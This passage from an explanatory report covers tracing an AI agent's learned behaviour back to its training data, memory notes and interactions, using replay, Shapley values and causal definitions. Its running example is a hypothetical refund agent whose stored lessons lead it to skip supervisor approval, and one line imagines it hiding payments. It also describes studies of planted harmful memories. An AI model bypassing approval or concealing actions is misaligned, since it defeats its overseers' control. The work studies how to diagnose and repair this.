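| Caution before any correction | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of a correction | 90% | 10% |
| Average final caution | 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 | 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4 |

Learning from the mistake raises the agent's final caution by 1.2 on average, the sum of two effects. It lowers caution by 2 when the correction is held fixed, whether present or absent. It also makes the correction 80 percentage points more likely, and the correction raises caution by 4, so this adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

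Rege proves that the interventional effect always splits in this way. For a small change in the learning weight,

interventional influence = average replay influence + Σ q′(c) F(c).

Here c stands for one possible future, and F(c) is the outcome for the original learner after that future. q′(c) is how fast the probability of c changes as the learning weight increases. The average is over the futures that the original learner might have had. (The split also works for the whole change in the example, because the effects there simply add up.)

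The probabilities of all the futures sum to 1, so the values of q′ sum to zero. The last term therefore vanishes if every future leads to the same outcome. It also vanishes if the learner doesn't affect which future happens, as with a fixed training set. Influence functions and the other methods in the previous section omit this term.

### A learning rule that reverses the sign

The signs differed in the examples because the numbers were chosen to make them differ. Rege proves that the same reversal can happen with an established learning rule. The learner chooses between two options and sees a reward only for the one it picks. In the shop's terms, it either asks the supervisor or pays at once, and the reward R is 1 for a good rating and 0 otherwise. If p is its probability of asking, the rule is

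- after asking: new logit(p) = logit(p) + ηR/p;
- after paying: new logit(p) = logit(p) − ηR/(1 − p),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and η is the learning rate. Because of the division, a reward counts for more when the learner was unlikely to choose that action.

In the proof, the learner starts with a 25% chance of asking. It asks and gets a reward, which raises that chance to exactly 50% at a learning rate of (log 3)/4. It then makes a second decision. The proof requires a learning rate above 1 for this decision, a reward every time the learner asks, and a reward nearly every time it pays. The table compares a learner that used the first reward with one that ignored it. It uses a learning rate of 1.5 and a 95% chance of a reward for paying.

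| Second decision | How likely: used / ignored | Final chance of asking: used / ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, gets a reward | 50% / 25% | 95.3% / 99.3% |
| Pays, gets a reward | 47.5% / 71.3% | 4.7% / 4.3% |
| Pays, gets no reward | 2.5% / 3.8% | 50% / 25% |

The learner that used the first reward ends with an average 51.1% chance of asking. In a fixed-log replay, the learner that did not use it is given the same second decisions in the same proportions and ends at 52.3%. By this test, learning from the first reward made the agent slightly less likely to ask. With recollection, the learner that did not use the reward makes its own second decision and ends at 28.8%, so learning from the first reward raised the chance of asking by 22.3 points.

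The replay result comes mostly from the top row. When a learner that still has only a 25% chance of asking does ask and gets a reward, its chance of asking rises much more, so it ends up higher. But it would reach that row only half as often. Usually it would pay, get a reward for paying and almost stop asking.

(Rege proves the reversal for small changes in the learning weight, while the table leaves out the whole update. The main text also gives an informal explanation in which a poor option earns nothing and the learner turns to the better one. That can't happen under this rule, because a reward of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

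### What fixed logs can't reveal

More fixed-log evidence would not necessarily solve the problem. Rege proves that such evidence would not be enough in general, even if the shop knew the probability of every future the original agent might have had and how the agent would end up after each one, for every possible learning weight.

The proof uses a set of environments that look identical until somebody changes the learner. In the shop's terms, a supervisor sends the original agent a correction half the time. With a change of ε in the learning weight, the chance of a correction becomes

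1/(1 + e^(−γε)),

where γ is how strongly the supervisor reacts to the agent's new behaviour. At ε = 0 the chance is 50% whatever γ is, so records of the original agent contain no information about γ. If the agent doesn't learn from the interaction at all (ε = −1), the chance stays at 50% for a supervisor with γ = 0. It falls to 2% for one with γ = 4 and rises to 98% for one with γ = −4. The final outcome in the proof depends only on whether the correction arrives, so every fixed-log replay gives the same answer for all three supervisors.

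This shows that logs can be misleading, but not how often they are. To get the missing evidence, the shop would have to change the agent and see how the supervisor responds.

### When logs are enough

Logs can be enough if the learner affects the future only through its recorded actions. The probability of the next interaction then has the form

D(context | history) × π(action | context) × P(reward | context, action, history),

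and only π, the probability of the agent's action, depends on its weights. An investigator can take futures recorded with the original agent and count each one more or less heavily, according to how likely the changed agent would have been to take the same actions. Suppose the original agent asks 20% of the time and the changed agent would ask 40% of the time. A future with one such decision counts double if the agent asked and 0.75 times if it paid.

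Rege also requires the investigator to know the learning rule and the action probabilities, and to be able to work out the final outcome from the recorded data. Any future possible for the changed agent must also have been possible for the original one.

Even if all this holds, the method needs many recorded futures that start from the same history. The shop has only one record of what happened after session 5. The counts can also become very uneven. After ten decisions like the one above, a future in which the agent asked every time would count 1,024 times, so a few unusual records could determine the estimate.

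### People who react to a changed agent

These conditions can hold even when users react to the agent, because the context can depend on anything in the recorded history, including the agent's last reply. If a customer gives up after a slow approval, the conditions still hold as long as the same history would have made that reaction equally likely with the changed agent.

The formula fails when people respond to something about the new agent that isn't in the log. A supervisor might read that the shop has released a new version and check it more closely. Customers might tell each other which requests now get paid. The shop might send harder cases to the version with better test scores. The next input would then depend on which version was running, even if the recorded history were the same word for word. Rege proves that logs no longer determine the interventional effect if the learner's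 state affects contexts or rewards in some unknown way.

A changed agent may also do things that the original never did, so no record exists of how people respond to them. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) gives an example with two image generators. People who used DALL-E 3 got better results than people who used the less capable DALL-E 2, partly because they wrote different prompts. The researchers separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model by running the prompts written for each model on both models.

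Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 measured the improvement from the better model alone. This fixed-log replay left out the improvement from rewritten prompts, which was a substantial share of the total. The researchers could measure that share only because real people had used DALL-E 3, since old DALL-E 2 sessions would not have shown how people respond to images that DALL-E 2 couldn't make.

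### Can simulated users stand in?

The shop can't repeat a month of real conversations with the same customers, but it could have language models play the customers and the supervisor. The models could respond to the changed agent as often as needed, so the shop could collect the later inputs again after each change. The results would depend on whether the simulated people react as real ones do.

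*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how 31 simulators and 451 people interacted with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably.

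Weak pushback from a simulated supervisor is a serious fault because it can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If the simulated supervisor in the second version of the example corrected the agent only half as often as the real one in both cases, the average final caution would be 4.8 with the learning and 5.2 without it. The real effect of +1.2 would then appear as −0.4, and running the simulation more times would not correct the error.

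Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

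Some of these errors may cancel when the shop compares two versions of an agent. If a simulated customer raises both versions' scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. But a simulator that treats the versions differently will bias the comparison. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether existing checks would catch this by making a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one selected agent. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of existing checks detected it. The paper proposes additional checks, including checks that each simulated replay keeps the original user's goals, constraints and character.

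A simulator might still help identify which later inputs could matter. Before relying on the size or sign of a simulated effect, the shop should compare the simulated reactions with those of real people, especially how often they correct the agent. The shop could also randomly assign new customers to the original or the changed agent. That would show how people respond from now on, but not how the past month's customers would have responded.

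### Small steps and short windows

Fixed-log replay can be a good approximation if each update is small. For the two-option learner, Rege proves that the gap between the average replay influence and the interventional influence shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the probability of each action stays away from 0 and 1. The influence itself shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so the gap becomes a smaller fraction of the influence as the rate falls.

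The guarantee weakens quickly as the history gets longer. If the learning rate η is constant, the outcome is the final probability of one action, and all the action probabilities stay between c and 1 − c, the gap is at most

n²η²/(16c³),

where n is the number of rounds still to come. With η = 0.001, c = 0.1 and 100 rounds left, this limit is 0.625, while the replay influence can't be larger than 0.0025. The true gap may be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't establish that replay is accurate in such a case.

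A compromise is to let the changed learner affect its future data for only the next L rounds. After that, the data follow the pattern the original learner would have produced from the same history, and the changed learner keeps learning from them. Setting L to 0 gives the average fixed-log replay, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection. For any L in between, the only error comes from leaving out the changed learner's effect on the data after those L rounds.

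Rege gives a formula for choosing L, but it requires limits on how sensitive the environment is and how much the possible outcomes differ, which the shop would rarely know. The shop could instead try longer and longer windows until the answer stops changing, but this could fail if an important reaction comes late. If the supervisor reviews the agent's payments once a month, every window shorter than a month would miss the correction and make the mistake look harmful.

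### Attribution within one round of training

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of earlier inputs shaping later ones by looking at one training round at a time. In each round of online reinforcement learning, as at Cursor, the current version of the model generates a batch of experience, which stays fixed while the model trains on it. Hu and colleagues score each record in the batch with a version of TracIn, the gradient-comparison method from the previous section. The score estimates how much the record helped or hurt the model's expected reward, or how much it encouraged a particular action.

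They tested the scores by returning to the start of a round, removing the records with negative scores and training again. This consistently gave a better model at the end of the round across their tasks, which included simple games and simulated driving. The most harmful records tended to be those where the software had wrongly rated an action as better or worse than expected.

Hu and colleagues then filtered the data in every round, and the models needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match the best results of ordinary training. Filtering also helped a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learn to write less toxic text. Removing random records instead made training much worse, so the scores contained useful information. But removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the records' effects don't simply add up.

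These results are good evidence that the method improves training, but weaker evidence about why a model behaves as it does, because the tests removed many records at once and measured the reward. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the model and its data depend on each other. When learning was nearly complete, most scores for the behaviour they traced were also close to zero and dominated by noise. An investigator who starts tracing a habit after it has formed may therefore find little in the most recent batch.

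### Following the effect into later rounds

A record can look harmful within its own round and still help in the long run. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found such records in LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The method estimates what would happen if the learner skipped one record and then continued, allowing later data to change. It separates the record's effect on later updates from its effect on which data the learner collects.

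Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training. They removed groups of records, retrained with new data in the later round, and measured the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the results.

| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Effect on later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Effect on later updates and on later data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

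Including the effect on later data made almost no difference. If that were true in general, the distinction between fixed-log replay and re-collection would matter little for weights. However, none of the methods predicted the results well, and adding a term that matters may not improve a weak predictor much. Two rounds also give the changed data little time to build up. A simulated robot's surroundings respond only to its movements, whereas a supervisor may also respond to news of an update. Liu and colleagues also say that the effect on later data need not always be small.

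They also used the scores to filter training data over windows of up to five rounds, and retrained the learner on the recorded data that remained. On average, this reduced the new experience needed to match ordinary training by 42.8%. They warn against much longer windows, because the recorded data then fit the retrained learner too poorly.

### Finding the responses that taught a behaviour

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution could find a known cause in online training. The study's software, BehaviorTrace, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, the model wrote its own responses and trained on them for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of its responses received a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

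In an earlier version of the set-up, Nautiyal confirmed that the bonus responses contributed to the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The methods then ranked all the responses from three new runs. The table shows what percentage of the top N responses in each ranking had earned the bonus, where N is the number of responses that earned it.

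| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similar to the behaviour's | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Most recent responses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

A result of four times chance is less impressive when compared with the second row, which uses no information about the behaviour. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with bonus responses tended to have larger gradients. The steps ranked highest were mostly those in which the model learned anything at all. Among those steps, every method was within 3 points of chance. This was almost inevitable, because the software had stored one gradient per step and couldn't tell the responses within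 a step apart.

The third row has zeros because the cause lay in the first 200 steps, which a window at the end of training doesn't include. Missing early causes like this is the main weakness of looking only at recent data.

Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response. By that stage the model nearly always wrote "QZXBT", so responses without it were unusual. A simple measure of each response's probability under the model identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the gradient's direction ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where guessing would give 50%. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second run's model, the 62% fell to 53%, which was no longer distinguishable from guessing. The strength of the behaviour also varied between runs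 with identical training settings, with 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts producing "QZXBT".

Nautiyal had to use newly generated responses for this part because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals. The study shows that a result from one run can reverse in the next, even when the cause is known and concentrated in a short period. It covers only one small model and one artificial word, and a text search would have found nearly all the bonus responses, so it doesn't show that attribution fails for every behaviour learned online.

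In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the behaviour, as long as Nautiyal measured the behaviour's gradient where the word occurred in real responses. In the gradient of a whole response, the other words obscured this similarity. Scoring individual words or passages might therefore work better than scoring whole conversations, although nobody has shown this for a habit such as skipping approval, which doesn't depend on a single word.

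## How is credit divided among inputs that act together?

Removing one input at a time gives a full account only if each input adds its own separate amount to the outcome. Notes in a memory store often don't behave that way. A note may matter only alongside another note, or stop mattering because another has the same effect. *Retrieval as Traversal* (2026) measures this for two memories, i and j, as

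interaction = V(S, i, j) − V(S, i) − V(S, j) + V(S),

where S is whatever else the agent has read and V is the value of the outcome. For the refund agent, V could be the rate at which it pays without asking. A positive interaction means that each memory adds to the other's effect, and a negative one means that they are at least partly redundant.

### Three patterns that single removals misread

Suppose the agent always pays without asking when it has read both of two notes, and never does otherwise. Deleting either note lowers the rate of paying without asking from 100% to 0%, so each note has a leave-one-out effect of 100 points. These effects add up to 200 points, even though deleting both notes lowers the rate by only 100. Shah describes the same double-counting for the steps of a run.

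If either of two notes is enough to cause the change, deleting one has no effect because the other is still there, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any number of interchangeable harmful memories, which is why MemAudit did badly on stores with many planted entries.

The order of the notes can matter too. Suppose the agent has one note to ask before large refunds and another that approvals are a formality, and it follows whichever comes later in its context. Only deleting the later note will then change its behaviour, so swapping the notes changes which deletion has an effect. An analysis that records only which notes were present will miss this, so the shop should also re-run the agent with the same notes in a different order.

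### Sharing credit among three notes

In a simplified version of the refund example with no randomness, three notes matter:

- A, a note in which the agent told itself to treat stored lessons and past cases as current policy;
- B, the lesson that approvals are a formality;
- C, the summary of the $720 refund paid directly to a customer.

The agent pays without asking if it has read A and at least one of B and C. Otherwise, it asks first. In session 41, it has read all three.

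Deleting A makes the agent ask again, so A's leave-one-out effect is 1. Deleting only B or only C changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0. But deleting B and C together also makes the agent ask again, so an investigator who tested only single deletions would wrongly rule them out.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The investigator starts with no notes, adds them one at a time, and credits any note whose addition changes the outcome. A note's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

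| Order of adding | What the agent does after each addition | Note that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | asks, pays, pays | B |
| A, C, B | asks, pays, pays | C |
| B, A, C | asks, pays, pays | A |
| B, C, A | asks, asks, pays | A |
| C, A, B | asks, pays, pays | A |
| C, B, A | asks, asks, pays | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. These orders are only a way of counting and don't represent when the agent received the notes or where the notes appear in its context, so Shapley values computed this way don't detect order effects.

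For n notes, the value of note i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other notes and v(S) is the outcome when the agent has read only S. According to Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, this is the only division of credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total effect, inputs with equal effects get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and an input's shares of several outcomes can be added together.

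### What a share leaves out

An input's Shapley value can differ from the effect of deleting that input. B has a share of 1/6, but deleting B changes nothing. Two notes get 1/2 each whether the agent needs both or either is enough. *TracLLM* (2025) proves that the responsible texts have positive Shapley values in both situations, so the values are useful for finding inputs that matter. But the shop can't tell from them whether deleting one of the two notes will work. It can tell from the interaction formula, which gives +1 when the agent needs both notes and −1 when either is enough.

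The shares also depend on how the investigator divides the history into parts. If the agent had written four interchangeable notes instead of B and C, A's share would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, and the four notes would split the remaining 1/5. If the investigator counted those four as a single note, that note and A would get 1/2 each, even though the agent behaves the same way in every case. The shop should therefore decide which near-copies to merge before it computes the shares.

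### Estimating the shares

With 20 notes there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Testing them all would cost over $5 million, at ten runs per subset and the 50 cents per run assumed earlier. Investigators therefore sample random orders. A hundred orders of 20 notes involve about 2,000 subsets, which would take 20,000 runs and cost $10,000.

Shah's Causal Agent Replay does this for the steps of a run. Steps in the subset keep their recorded actions, and the agent chooses again at every other step. The software adds steps to the subset one at a time in a random order, measures the rate of bad outcomes for each subset, then repeats the process in the reverse order.

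Shah tested the estimator on a synthetic run that goes wrong only if two steps both fail, with a third step that has no effect. The true total effect is 0.91, which implies that each step fails 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The two steps should therefore split the effect equally, at 0.455 each. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to 0.909. Resampling single steps should give 0.91 for the first step, because that also redraws the second, and 0.70 for the second. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

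The software runs a subset again whenever it comes up in a new order. Reusing the old result would save money, but it would hide the randomness of the runs and make the estimates look more certain than they are. Shah also avoids a shortcut from Data Shapley, a version of the method for training data. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that Data Shapley stops partway through an order once new additions make a negligible difference, and counts the rest as zero. In the order B, C, A, the first two notes make no difference, so stopping there would give A no credit.

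Scoring each run can also add noise. *MemLens* (2026) computes Shapley values for an agent's memories but has a language model judge how useful they are. Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can score, such as whether the agent paid without asking.

Many subsets also describe histories that could never have occurred, and more runs won't fix this. The lesson, for example, could not have existed without the supervisor's remark. If ten of the 20 notes each came from a different one of the other ten, only about 6% of the subsets could have arisen naturally. This doesn't matter when a technician is choosing what to delete, because deletion can create any of these combinations, but it matters a lot if the shop wants to explain how the habit developed.

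### Why ordinary logs can't supply the shares

The shop's logs show which notes the agent read and what it did in past sessions, but Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that these records can't determine each note's value if the software always fetches the same number of notes. Suppose it always fetches two, and each note adds a fixed amount to the rate of unapproved payments. Raising every note's value by 10 percentage points and lowering the baseline by 20 leaves the prediction for every session unchanged. A log of any length can at best show that one note has a larger effect than another, not whether a particular note has any effect.

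The effects of notes that the software always fetches together can't be separated either. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found that the logs didn't determine the value of a single memory in any of them.

The proposed remedy, LEDGER, varies the number of memories fetched and adds relevant ones that the software has rarely used. In one question-answering benchmark, this raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, while the agent's accuracy fell by 2.6 points. LEDGER's confidence intervals are still valid only if other influences average out to zero for every set of fetched memories. That condition fails, for example, if the software fetches a particular memory mainly for refund disputes.

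### Causes without shares

Philosophers and computer scientists have another way of dealing with redundancy, which doesn't divide credit. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses actual causation, which concerns particular events, such as whether David's smoking caused his cancer. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for it. This test fails in a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle otherwise, so Suzy's throw doesn't pass the test, but most people still call it the cause.

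Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more elaborate test in 2001. In Halpern's modified version, a set of facts X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both happened;
- changing X would have prevented the outcome, with some other facts (possibly none) held as they actually were;
- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the refund example, A is a cause, but B alone is not, because the agent would still have paid after reading A and C. B and C together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. The two earlier versions of the definition count B and C as separate causes because they let the investigator test B while imagining that C is absent.

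If the model contains only the three notes and the payment, the causes are exactly the minimal removals that restore the old behaviour: A alone, or B and C together. (A removal is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.) The causes can change when the model also includes steps between the notes and the payment. Suppose the agent always has A in its context and searches for a precedent, stopping at the first one it finds. In session 41 it finds B and never reads C. If B had been missing from the store, the agent would have found C and paid anyway.

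Deleting B from the store therefore changes nothing. But if the investigator removes B and still keeps the agent from reading C, the agent asks for approval. By this test B is a cause and C is not, as with Suzy and Billy. Shapley values based on the contents of the store would still give B and C equal shares. To run this test as a replay, the investigator cuts B from the recorded context without letting another note take its place.

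Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that input. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes must change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Their Shapley values would be 1/11. The methods give these answers for the three notes:

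| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halpern's modified definition | Cause | Part of a cause with C | Part of a cause with B |

Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. His examples show that adding a variable to the model can change what counts as a cause. For an agent that acts partly at random, the causal test also requires exact replay.

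### Shares or a smallest removal?

Shares are useful for comparing sources across many incidents. For example, the shop can add up each source's Shapley values to find out whether customers' messages, supervisors' remarks or the agent's own notes contributed most to 200 unapproved payments.

To repair the agent, the shop needs a set of notes whose removal restores the old behaviour. The smallest such set isn't always the best choice. Deleting A alone might make the agent ignore every stored lesson, including the good ones, while deleting B and C could do less damage. The shop should test each minimal removal on ordinary tasks before choosing.

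MeClear uses Shapley values to search for such a set. It uses 16 random orderings to estimate the values of five fetched memories, then ranks the harmful ones. It hides the worst memory, then the worst two, and so on, checking the agent's answer each time, and picks the smallest set whose removal improves the answer most. The memories stay in the store because one that harms this task may help with another.

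Yang and colleagues tested MeClear on 745 cases with planted errors. When one memory was harmful, leave-one-out removal restored the right answer in 87.2% of cases and MeClear in 89.6%. When two memories were harmful and either alone could cause the error, the rates were 6.3% for leave-one-out removal and 68.4% for MeClear.

In the 85 cases where two memories jointly caused harm, MeClear restored the right answer in 91.8%. Leave-one-out removal never identified exactly the right pair, but the overall results imply that it also restored the right answer in roughly nine out of ten of these cases. Removing one of two jointly harmful memories can be enough to correct the answer, so a method can repair the agent without identifying every memory that contributed.

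Shares estimated from sixteen orders aren't very precise. In one case, two paraphrases of the same false date got values of −0.09 and −0.22, although the values should have been about equal. Five memories have only 32 subsets, so testing every subset would have been feasible. MeClear also often hid harmless memories along with the harmful ones.

### Groups of training examples

Training examples can be redundant in the same way. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 9. The agent skips approval if the weight is above 3. The average is 5.25, so it skips approval. Without one of the 9s the average is 4, and it still skips approval. Without both the average is 1.5, and the agent asks for approval. Each 9 therefore has no leave-one-out effect on the behaviour, even though the pair is responsible for it.

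One remedy is to remove groups of examples and retrain. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that measuring every leave-one-out effect for n examples requires training n + 1 models, which is 2,001 for the shop's conversations. With 20 groups of 100, it takes 21 models, and testing every pair of groups takes another 190. If the conversations that produced the habit are spread evenly over the groups, removing one group leaves 95% of them in place. Grouping by topic or supervisor is more likely to keep them together.

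Data Shapley divides credit among training examples, where v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the subset S. Every new subset therefore needs its own training run. Wang and colleagues add that the resulting score describes an example's average contribution to the training procedure, not its contribution to the model the developer released.

### Credit within a single training run

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures how the final model from a particular training run would differ if one step had skipped an example and every other step had used the same data in the same order. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* estimates this difference for large models.

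In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, also concerns one run but divides the credit at each step. It computes how much each example in the batch contributed to the change in a test loss, then adds up the example's shares over all steps. For example z, the share at one step is approximately

−η g_test · g_z + (η²/2) g_zᵀ H Σⱼ gⱼ,

where η is the learning rate, each g is a gradient, H is the curvature of the test loss, and the sum covers the whole batch. A negative share means that the example lowered the test loss. The first term on its own is the TracIn score from an earlier section. The second reduces an example's credit when other examples in the batch push the weights the same way.

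In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.25 and a test loss of ½(θ − 8)². If the training example 8 is alone in its batch, it lowers the test loss from 32 to 18 and gets credit for 14. If the batch also contains an exact copy, the two together lower the loss by 24 and get credit for 12 each.

If the two copies are in separate steps, the loss falls from 32 to 18 and then to about 10.1. The methods now disagree about who deserves the credit for the total reduction of 21.9:

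| Method | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | 7.9 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Data Shapley with retraining | 10.9 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 14.0 | 7.9 | 21.9 |

In-Run Data Shapley gives more credit to the first copy because it evaluates each step from the original run's weights at that point. It doesn't account for the larger effect the second copy would have had if the first had been missing. A high value for an early conversation therefore doesn't mean that removing it would have changed the final model much.

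Training with this method takes about as long as usual with the first term alone, and about twice as long with both terms. But the developer has to choose the test data before training starts, or save checkpoints and approximate the values later. A shop that discovered the unapproved payments after training would need those checkpoints.

### Early and late examples

In the earlier one-weight example, the number 9 had a larger effect when it came last than when it came first. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* reports similar differences in language models. For Pythia-410M, a small model trained on part of a large text collection called the Pile, the estimated influence of the training data was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end.

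Redundancy explains part of this pattern. An early text about quantum computing loses more influence when many later texts cover the same subject, because the model would have learned it from them anyway.

The study also trained GPT-2, an older language model, in three passes over the same articles. The test passage was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game, so that text should have ranked as the most influential. But after the first pass, a text about the history of war ranked higher. The copied text ranked first only after the second and third passes.

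Wang and colleagues found that the value of a category of data can change during training. For a test passage about mathematics, general web pages helped GPT-2 in the first few steps, then did some harm, and finally had almost no effect.

Most of this evidence comes from estimates rather than from removing data and retraining. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the trajectory-specific estimates closely matched the effects of actual removals. The check for Pythia was indirect. Selecting better data only near the start and in the later part of training worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Both methods assume a simpler training algorithm than the one most developers use. The peak at the start may not appear in the shop's fine-tuning, which begins from a model that has already learned the basics of language.

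Rege argues that when a model learns from its own interactions, changes should be attributed to each occurrence of an example rather than to its content. If the shop trained on the same conversation in March and May, it should treat the two occurrences as separate inputs with separate effects. Both single-run methods can do this, but like fixed-log replay, they measure only direct effects.

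## Did the input create the disposition or only bring it out?

Suppose the shop deletes the lesson ("approvals are a formality") and the agent goes back to asking for approval. Its behaviour depended on the lesson, but there are two possible explanations. The lesson may have given the agent a new disposition, meaning a tendency that would show up across many situations. Or the model may have already leaned towards skipping approval, and the lesson gave it an occasion to do so. Deleting the lesson would have the same result either way, because it would remove either the new disposition or the occasion to act on the old one.

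Two invented agents show how little the shop can learn from deletion. One roughly follows its notes, while the other already leans towards paying and needs only an excuse. The table shows how often each pays without asking when the shop replaces the lesson with different text.

| Text in the lesson's place | Agent that follows its notes | Agent that leans towards paying |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson itself | 90% | 90% |
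| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| A note about opening hours | 30% | 30% |
| "Customers dislike waiting" | 35% | 80% |
| "Ask before every refund" | 2% | 25% |

An ablation covers the first two rows, and a placebo adds the third. The agents differ only in the last two.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, developed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), helps to state the difference exactly. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) defines a triggering cause as an earlier event or condition that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause makes a triggering cause produce its effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

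Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that a fall in temperature triggers to turn on a heater. It turns on the heater and not the washing machine because of how somebody wired it, perhaps years ago. The wiring is a structuring cause of the heater turning on, but it was also a triggering cause of the connection between thermostat and heater. An event is therefore a structuring cause only relative to a particular effect and a background condition.

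Whether the lesson created the refund agent's disposition to pay or only brought it out depends on whether we count the memory store as part of the system. If we do, writing the lesson in session 18 was a structuring cause, because it set the agent up to respond to large requests by paying, and the $640 request triggered the payment. If the system is the model alone, the lesson is part of the trigger, because it arrives in the same input text as the request. The structuring cause is then the training that made the model respond to such text by paying.

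People can agree on every fact about the lesson and still disagree about whether it "created" the habit, because they have different systems in mind. But whatever we call the cause, the two agents in the table would behave differently after the next note.

Dretske used the distinction to explain how the content of a belief can matter to what a person does, and critics have objected to that use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* raises the worry that structuring happens during learning, whereas we normally think that beliefs matter when we act. Ludwig adds that we could explain someone's action by their reasons even if we thought they had existed for only five minutes. A restored copy of an agent is close to this case, since it may be five minutes old and the shop can still explain its payment by the lesson in its context. How a disposition arose is therefore a separate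 question from what form it has now.

### What "created" can mean when the weights stay the same

If nobody has trained the model since release, its weights already determined how likely it was to pay after reading any possible text, including a lesson nobody had written yet. In that sense, the lesson didn't create the disposition to pay. But this argument is too broad, because it also implies that the model already had a disposition to do whatever any text could make it do, including asking for approval every time.

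A more useful question is how much of the behaviour the note specifies. Suppose a note tells the agent to pay refunds under $700 at once if the customer's surname begins with K, and the agent does that. The rule came from the note, and the model contributed only a general habit of following notes. If the agent reads the lesson and starts hiding payments from the supervisor, the model contributed much more, because the lesson doesn't mention hiding anything.

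Measurements inside a model can show whether a memory activates a representation the model already had. Dabas and colleagues found that memories biased toward a trait, such as impatience, pushed Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity in the same directions as explicit orders to show that trait. The model could therefore represent impatience before it read the memories. This doesn't mean the model was already impatient, because an order to be impatient has the same effect, and few people would say that an agent obeying that order had been impatient all along.

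### Do the values belong to the agent or the model?

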